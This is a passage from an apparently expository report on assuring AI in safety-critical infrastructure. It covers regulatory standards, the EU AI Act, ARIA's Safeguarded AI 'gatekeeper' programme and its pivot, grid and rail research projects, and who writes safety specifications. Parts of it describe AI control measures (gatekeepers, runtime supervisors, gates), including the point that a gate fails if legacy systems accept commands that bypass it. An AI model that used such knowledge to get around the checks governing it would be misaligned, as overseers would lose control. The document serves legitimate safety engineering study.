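Developers also benefit from reaching a favourable conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in flight and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for more than 30 years.

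### What each sector's documents say

None of the documents in the table requires a formal proof about a neural network.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, road vehicles | Published in 2024 | Recommended for high-risk systems |
| UL 4600, autonomous vehicles | Published, voluntary | Accepted as evidence |
| EN 50716, railway software | Published in 2023 | Highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4, for conventional software |
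| IEC 61511, process plants | In force | Absent for neural networks, which it does not consider |
| AI trustworthiness rules of EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency | Proposed | Under study as acceptable evidence |
| ED-324/ARP6983, aviation | Draft | Not settled until publication |
| Principles of the ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator | In force | Accepted as evidence |
| Reliability standards of NERC, for North American grids | In force | Absent |
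| Joint guidance on AI in operational technology | Published in 2025, advisory | Absent |
| EU AI Act | In force, with high-risk duties postponed | Absent |

Fink and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 and two related international documents recommend formal methods for high-risk systems and divide the work among three specialists. A safety engineer derives a requirement from the risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into a limit such as "never above 60°C", and a formal methods expert writes the limit as a formula that a tool can check. They usually need several rounds, partly because the safety and control engineers may know little about formal methods.

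UL 4600 requires a safety case but leaves the choice of evidence largely to the developer, so the weight of a proof depends on the claim it supports. For software that people write, EN 50716 continues to support formal development of the kind used on Paris's line 14, but it gives no method for approving a trained neural network. Projects such as ADA-PMB avoid this problem by leaving the interlocking unchanged.

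The ONR also sets goals instead of prescribing techniques. Plant operators must show that they have reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Formal analysis has been part of these safety arguments for decades. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station that opened in 1995, engineers used the mathematical analysis tool MALPAS to check the reactor protection system's code against its specification.

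The ONR is still gathering advice on AI. It commissioned Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), but the report is not official policy. The report identifies the lack of a specification as a central problem, because engineers can't easily analyse a component's hazards, or test it adequately, without knowing exactly what it should do. Adelard recommends analysing the whole system around the AI before the AI itself. It also considers continuous learning infeasible to assure in most cases, since the developer would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe.

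NERC's mandatory standards specify how the grid must perform, how companies protect their computers and which control-room staff need certification, but not how to verify control software. In their joint guidance of December 2025, American, Australian and other security agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions and ask operators to keep people involved and plan for failures. A company that installed a gate like TwinGridShield would have a formal result, but no rule would give the company credit for it.

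### Aviation's unfinished rules

Aviation has the most detailed plans for learned systems. In November 2025, EASA (2026) published proposed rules for AI that assists people or works with them under human oversight. The comment period closed in March, but AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also issued draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on systems that operate with no person present.

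EASA's central idea is learning assurance, which extends the old development rules to data and training. Developers must show that the data represent the intended conditions, that the network works on inputs it has not seen, and that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output. They must also trace each version of the network to the data and training run that produced it. This record substitutes for the trail from requirement to code, which a neural network lacks. It helps investigators find the source of an error but does not prove that the network is safe.

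In a 2023 project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, EASA found that formal methods can provide evidence of a neural network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools would have to scale to larger networks. EASA has not turned this finding into a rule, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools or methods developers should use to meet the agency's objectives.

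ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States) is meant to give European and American regulators a common standard. Its first edition was due in mid-2026, but *WG-114*, the EUROCAE web page of the committee writing it, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition covers only levels C and D, and EASA will not initially accept learned components at levels A or B. The ACAS Xu networks do a similar job to the collision-avoidance software on today's airliners, which is normally level B, so they might fall outside the first edition.

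The US Federal Aviation Administration works from individual applications. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D, and the pilot makes the decision. The agency worries that ED-324 focuses on how developers build a network rather than on the finished product. It wants measurements of the product, including expected error and sensitivity to changes in input. Proofs suit this approach well because they start from the trained network, and a proof of local robustness bounds its sensitivity.

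### The EU AI Act and infrastructure

The EU AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that these include safety components used in managing road traffic and supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers will have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The Act does not specify a verification method, and providers of infrastructure systems can assess their own compliance.

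These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Suppliers have a reason to release systems early and avoid significant design changes, because a system already on the market by the relevant date need not meet the new duties until its design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

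Most of the Act does not apply directly to trains, aircraft and cars. Instead, regulators must take its requirements into account when they write rules for each sector. EASA's proposal is the first large example.

The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider decides the intended purpose, and tools meant only to assist users or optimise performance do not serve a safety function. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists examples of high-risk AI from the Commission's draft guidelines, including AI that adjusts traffic lights to protect people and AI that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor stability.

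An agent that switches power lines to save money is harder to classify. It appears to meet the second half of the definition, because its failure could black out a hospital. But Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not necessary for it to function. On that reading, an AI that only monitors the grid could face stricter duties than one that runs it. Because only the definition is binding, a careful supplier would assume that the duties apply.

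Companies will also need somewhere to produce the evidence. CORDIS's *Accelerating trustworthy AI for Europe's energy transition* describes AI-EFFECT, an EU project that links laboratories in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Portugal to test AI for energy systems. The German site will compare AI with conventional engineering methods for relieving congested distribution grids.

### Do the standards keep out safer systems?

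Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment manufacturers, warn that separate American and European approvals could make it too expensive to introduce useful AI, such as helicopter systems that detect obstacles or find casualties in poor visibility. EASA says that some AI applications reduce risks in ways conventional methods cannot.

Road data provide stronger support for this view. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. At an average of 25 miles per hour, these rates are about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ and 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. SIL 1, the weakest level, allows at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Other drivers caused many of the crashes, so these are not failure rates of Waymo's software. Still, a regulator who applied the SIL 1 limit to injury crashes would reject Waymo's cars even though their injury crash rate is far lower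 than that of human drivers.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes the opposite view in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, arguing that AI must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. The argument does not depend on pilots' interest in keeping decisions with people, because nobody can yet show by testing or proof that a large network is reliable enough at levels A and B.

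Which side is right depends largely on what the learned system would replace. A railway interlocking already runs on software that engineers can prove correct, so a learned version would add risk for little benefit. But drivers now detect people on the track by eye, and no conventional program does this well. For such tasks, comparing the system with human performance is more informative than requiring a failure rate that neither people nor neural networks can meet.

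Even good average performance does not replace a hazard analysis, which examines what a car will do at a closed freeway lane before the car encounters one.

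## How do industrial partners shape the choice of methods?

Few regulators prescribe a verification method, so developers usually choose one together with the companies that will run the system. Researchers need access to those companies' equipment, operating data and control rooms. Three publicly funded programmes have brought researchers and companies together in transport and energy, but only the British programme, Safeguarded AI, set out to produce mathematical guarantees.

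### ARIA's gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, backs the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, but its previous director, David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed it around a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep an agent within agreed limits. General-purpose AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for a proof, and train a network that is easy to verify. The gates described earlier check one command at a time, whereas the gatekeeper was meant to prove, before deployment, a limit on the probability that the agent would cause serious harm.

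The final aim was for an organisation to run such a system in its daily operations. ARIA had planned to fund the application teams last, but after public feedback it moved them to second, after the theory, so that users' needs could influence the tools.

In August 2024, Ammann's programme offered £5.4 million for about ten pilot projects, with more than £8 million to follow for two to four larger ones. It invited product developers and their future customers. Customers were to supply information, data and a record of their current operations' performance, which would give researchers a baseline to improve on. Developers were to write a series of test problems, starting with simple ones.

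ARIA also limited eligible industrial problems to those where the science was settled, the system's behaviour was predictable in principle, and an existing controller was available for comparison. Examples included power dispatch and railway signal control. These conditions favour problems with good world models, so the choice of method came first and influenced which partners were chosen.

### The energy and transport pilots

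Nine teams received funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Those working on energy and transport included SAGEflex at Oxford, SAINTES at Exeter and SAFER-ADS at York.

SAGEflex aimed to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries with multi-agent reinforcement learning. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* says grid operators have not adopted this technique because it lacks safety guarantees. Thomas Morstyn, who led the project, calls the lack of rigorous safeguards "the fundamental gap for industry adoption". The researchers planned to write safety specifications and test problems, build a software platform, and extend it to work with ARIA's gatekeeper.

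The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* lists only Oxford researchers on the project team. The project ran from February 2025 to May 2026. Industry contributed mainly data to GradMAP, the project's training method for a thousand home devices. Zhou and colleagues used measured household demand and a real tariff from the supplier Octopus Energy. They assumed that the network operator, or a company managing customers' devices, would have a model of the feeder.

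Practical constraints also determined the design of GradMAP. A central controller would have to communicate with every home and would raise privacy questions. Separate agents are easier to deploy but, as the feeder study showed, harder to prove safe. GradMAP is not a gatekeeper, and neither is the one other key output that PSAL Oxford lists, a method that uses reinforcement learning to adjust the power limits of processors in AI data centres to help stabilise grid frequency.

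SAFER-ADS received £460,000 to study how large, general-purpose AI models could drive cars safely. Car makers already have methods for assuring narrow components, such as a network that classifies objects. The University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) describes a plan to test in simulation how those methods work when extended to models with much broader functions. The team would also write a safety case that fits current automotive standards. Manufacturers need approval under those standards, so a proof in an unfamiliar format would be of limited use.

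### Why ARIA turned to cybersecurity

In November 2025, ARIA stopped the part of the programme meant to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled the second phase of applications in physical systems.

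One reason was that the original strategy depended on how companies would release powerful AI. ARIA had hoped to show that they could deploy it through gatekeepers instead of offering it to everyone as a general chatbot. Ammann's team concluded from rapid progress that the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available was wrong. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

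Cybersecurity also offered quicker results. Researchers can find out within weeks whether a program withstands an attack, whereas a grid operator may need years to approve a trial. AI is also making attacks cheaper and increasing the number of capable attackers, according to Ammann's cybersecurity call. The shift to cybersecurity reversed ARIA's 2024 decision to leave verified software out of its call for applications. ARIA had excluded it because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable.

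These reasons do not suggest that the pilots failed or that industry rejected proof. But the cancelled phase was supposed to test whether an operator would put a guaranteed system into daily use, and that question is still open.

ARIA let the pilots finish and considered extending a few. Cybersecurity work could also benefit energy and transport. Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for connections in power grids and air traffic control that once used dedicated wires and now use the internet. Such a firewall could stop an attacker from sending a false command, but it would not show that a genuine command is safe for the grid. Ammann's programme now funds teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the software.

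Ammann intends to return to energy and transport as the tools mature, and leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027. The programme ends that year, so a new call would leave less than a year for the work, but ARIA had planned 12 to 15 months for the pilots alone.

### AI4REALNET and the control room

The European Union's AI4REALNET project began with the needs of grid, rail and air traffic operators. Its coordinator, Bessa (2026, *AINETUS*), reports that it has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027.

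Industry's most important technical contribution has been simulators. The French grid operator RTE developed Grid2Op, and the Swiss railway SBB developed Flatland with partners. The project uses both alongside BlueSky, an air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology. RTE also helps write the tests that researchers use. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) presents a new grid benchmark for teams of agents, and three of the eight researchers behind it work at RTE.

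A simulator makes reinforcement learning and testing much easier to use than formal proof. A researcher can send an action to the Grid2Op simulator and receive the next state of the grid, which is all that reinforcement learning or a test needs. A proof also requires the grid's equations and the full range of possible disturbances, in a form that a verifier can read. Researchers who receive only a simulator from an industrial partner have to write that description themselves.

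Above all, the operators demanded a clear role for people. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* lists three levels of automation: full human control, joint learning, and full AI control. Bessa says that "Humans remain accountable" while AI becomes increasingly important for decision support. Much of the project's research therefore concerns what an operator needs to know before accepting a recommendation.

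One tool predicts when an agent is likely to fail, so that a person can take over early. Others estimate uncertainty using conformal prediction or evidential networks. An evidential network estimates how much evidence supports its answer, so it should report low confidence in unfamiliar situations. These estimates help a person who can run a conventional power-flow calculation when in doubt. Under full AI control, nobody would make that check, so the software would need a gate or a backup controller to act on the warning.

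To test its systems, the project defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. Some indicators measure technical performance, such as how well a system recovers after a disturbance, and others measure operators' trust and workload. Programs called perturbation agents simulate failures and cyberattacks. The indicators and scenarios allow a broad comparison between sectors, but good scores apply only to the simulated disturbances. A program that estimates power flows has a similar limit. Its training rewards it for satisfying the rule that the power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it, which makes violations smaller but doesn't rule them out.

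The project's rail research gives machine learning a more limited role. A slow algorithm first finds the best routes for a set of trains. Researchers then train a model to adjust the weights on a map of the track so that a much faster planner chooses similar routes. Because the planner still produces the routes, engineers can analyse it as conventional software, whatever weights it receives.

The grid tools are available as open-source software called AINETUS. LF Energy's *AINETUS* lists RTE and the Dutch-German operator TenneT among the software's main contributors. It also identifies several barriers to adoption: opaque recommendations, research software that does not fit into control rooms, and too little attention to operators' trust. The software is therefore designed to work with existing tools, including a notification system that control centres use. It currently focuses on relieving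 congestion by switching lines or changing generation, and voltage control is planned. The project is still in LF Energy's "sandbox" stage, which is for early projects.

How well a tool fits into the control room matters because operators already have too many screens to watch. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis with a company mentor, describes more frequent congestion, narrower safety margins and information spread across several systems. A formally verified recommendation would be of little help if the operator had to search for it in another window.

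### Looking for people on the track

Siemens led the German project safe.trAIn, which aimed to make driverless regional trains possible and ended in March 2025. Driverless metros usually run in tunnels or behind fences, but regional lines have level crossings and open track, where a driver watches for people and obstacles. A driverless train needs a system to detect them.

That is difficult at a train's braking distance. With the deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared and the two-second delay used earlier, a train at 100 kilometres per hour needs about 830 metres to stop. At that distance, a camera with a 10-degree field of view covers a strip about 145 metres wide. If its images are 1,920 pixels wide, a person half a metre across takes up only about seven pixels.

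The manufacturers needed evidence acceptable to a railway safety assessor, even though the network had no complete specification. The project developed a safety architecture that divides the safety argument between the network and the parts around it. Engineers can then set separate requirements for the sensors, the detection software and the reaction to a fault, and use a different method for each.

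It also produced a virtual test field, where engineers can vary a person's position, the light and the weather across thousands of tests that they could not run with people in front of real trains. The value of these tests depends on whether the network responds to simulated images as it does to real ones. If it detects a simulated person more easily because the outline is sharper, the tests will overestimate its performance. Engineers need recordings from real track to measure that difference.

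The project also led to two draft standards, which could save the next manufacturer from negotiating every kind of evidence again. However, regulators do not have to accept the evidence set out in a draft, and a well-organised safety argument does not make up for a network that fails to detect too many people.

### The pressures on a project

Practitioners know requirements that do not appear in any textbook, such as DB InfraGO's need to treat competing train companies equally. To collect such knowledge, another ARIA pilot interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains. Measurements from industry can also correct simplified models. Zhou and colleagues note that studies often assume a battery is equally efficient at every power level to simplify the mathematics. They instead used curves fitted to measurements, which show that real batteries are less efficient at low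 power. The curves make the world model more accurate but add nonlinear equations that a verifier would have to handle.

Confidentiality often makes proof harder. To verify a network with a tool such as α,β-CROWN, engineers need its weights, which a supplier may regard as a trade secret. A customer can put a gate around the same network without seeing the weights, because the gate only reads the network's commands. Grid operators also have reasons to keep detailed maps of their grids confidential. Ammann's programme is interested in proofs that outsiders could check without seeing the confidential information behind them. Such a proof would also have to show that it applies to the version of the system in use.

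Existing equipment also shapes the choice of methods. Trains and substations remain in service for decades, and replacing a working safety system is expensive and creates new risks, so engineers tend to add AI outside that system. This can preserve a strong guarantee, as when a dispatching assistant leaves the interlocking unchanged. However, a new gate cannot be enforced if an old control system accepts commands that bypass it.

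The cost of approval favours small components that rarely change. If a supplier retrains a network every month and each approval takes six weeks, the approved version will always be out of date. A supervisor like the train's can stay approved through many retrainings of the network. Companies therefore have a good economic reason to prefer this design even where a verifier could handle the whole network.

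Liability gives suppliers a reason to sell systems that advise operators instead of systems that control equipment, since a supplier may hope to reduce its exposure by leaving the decision to the operator. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, EU law treats software, including AI, as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not negligent. The EU AI Act adds to this incentive by placing lighter requirements on tools that only assist users. Formal guarantees could make responsibility clearer, since they list the assumptions that each party has to uphold. A software supplier could be responsible for the supervisor's calculation, and the railway for the condition of the brakes.

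Operators have their own reasons for keeping the decision, since they answer for a blackout or a collision and may know about a repair crew or a faulty meter that is missing from the model. But an operator who has to decide within seconds, with little information, may be unable to use that knowledge, so keeping the decision with operators protects the public only if they have the time and the means to disagree.

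### Does industry pull research away from proof?

At first sight, the three programmes suggest that industrial partners do influence the choice of methods. AI4REALNET works closely with operators and relies mainly on advice, simulation and uncertainty estimates. A manufacturer led safe.trAIn, which relied on architecture and testing. ARIA began with the strongest commitment to proof of the three, but cancelled its larger projects in physical systems before any operator had used their results.

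But industrial partners may not have caused these choices, since researchers working without them face the same technical limits. Obstacle detection has no complete specification, so safe.trAIn could not have proved its network safe even without industrial partners. SAGEflex had no company on its listed team and still produced a penalty for violations instead of a proof.

Companies have also chosen proof where it was practical. DB InfraGO chose an optimiser with a provable bound on plan quality over a learned dispatcher. Railway suppliers used the B method on line 14 of the Paris Metro, and Boeing's helicopter carried a verified operating system kernel in the HACMS tests. ARIA's cybersecurity teams are expected to deliver software ready for real use and must prove more about it than most developers do. In each case, the proof covers software or a mathematical model that people can specify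 precisely.

Industrial partners seem to change what researchers try to prove. A university team can publish a theorem about a whole simulated feeder, but a company needs a result that stays valid after the next software update, on equipment it already owns, so a proof about a small supervisor is more useful to it. Ammann's plans for physical systems include such a design, in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup are certified together. A runtime check of this kind should not be treated as equivalent to unchecked advice, because it moves the proof to a different component rather than removing it.

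Three programmes are too few to separate industry's influence from the difficulty of the task. A better test would be to give teams with and without industrial partners the same small controller, one that current tools can verify, and compare the methods they choose.

### Who writes the specification?

Partners who supply the requirements can also leave out those that are inconvenient for them, and a verifier will not notice.

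Suppose the voltage on a grid feeder is 0.01 per unit too high, and two homes can reduce their solar output. Each kilowatt removed at the far end of the feeder lowers the voltage by 0.002, while each kilowatt removed near the substation lowers it by 0.001. The smallest total cut that fixes the voltage is 5 kilowatts, all from the far home. Equal cuts would be 3.3 kilowatts each, or 6.7 in total. If the specification covers only voltage and the total cut, the agent will choose the far home every time, and a proof that the voltage stays within its limits will still be correct.

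GradMAP minimises the total cost across all homes, and Zhou and colleagues state that the fair sharing of profits is outside their study. On the test day described earlier, keeping closer to the voltage limits raised the total cost from $4,452 to $4,724. The households paying the extra $272 have a stake in how the agents divide it, but they do not write the specification.

Developers can also influence the rules on evidence. Wayve, which develops self-driving technology, worked with the University of Warwick on a framework for testing the datasets behind automated vehicles. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) reports that a Warwick professor presented the framework to a United Nations working party on vehicle regulation. Wayve's experience is valuable, and its involvement is not evidence of bias, but a company could favour tests that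 its own data already pass. Regulators therefore need people without a stake in the result to examine the framework too.

Outsiders can check what a guarantee would cover only if they can read the requirements. ARIA allowed its partners to mark information about their specifications as confidential, and promised not to share it beyond the programme without permission. That probably persuaded more companies to take part, but it also prevents the public from making this check. A company could publish the limits and assumptions while withholding its network weights and customer data.

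Partners sometimes look beyond their narrow interests. DB InfraGO's demand for equal treatment of train companies made its specification stricter. Ammann's programme funds research on how affected people can help set acceptable risks. For the feeder, that would mean asking households how to share the cuts before anyone trains the agents, then adding their answer to the specification as a limit on how much any one home can lose.
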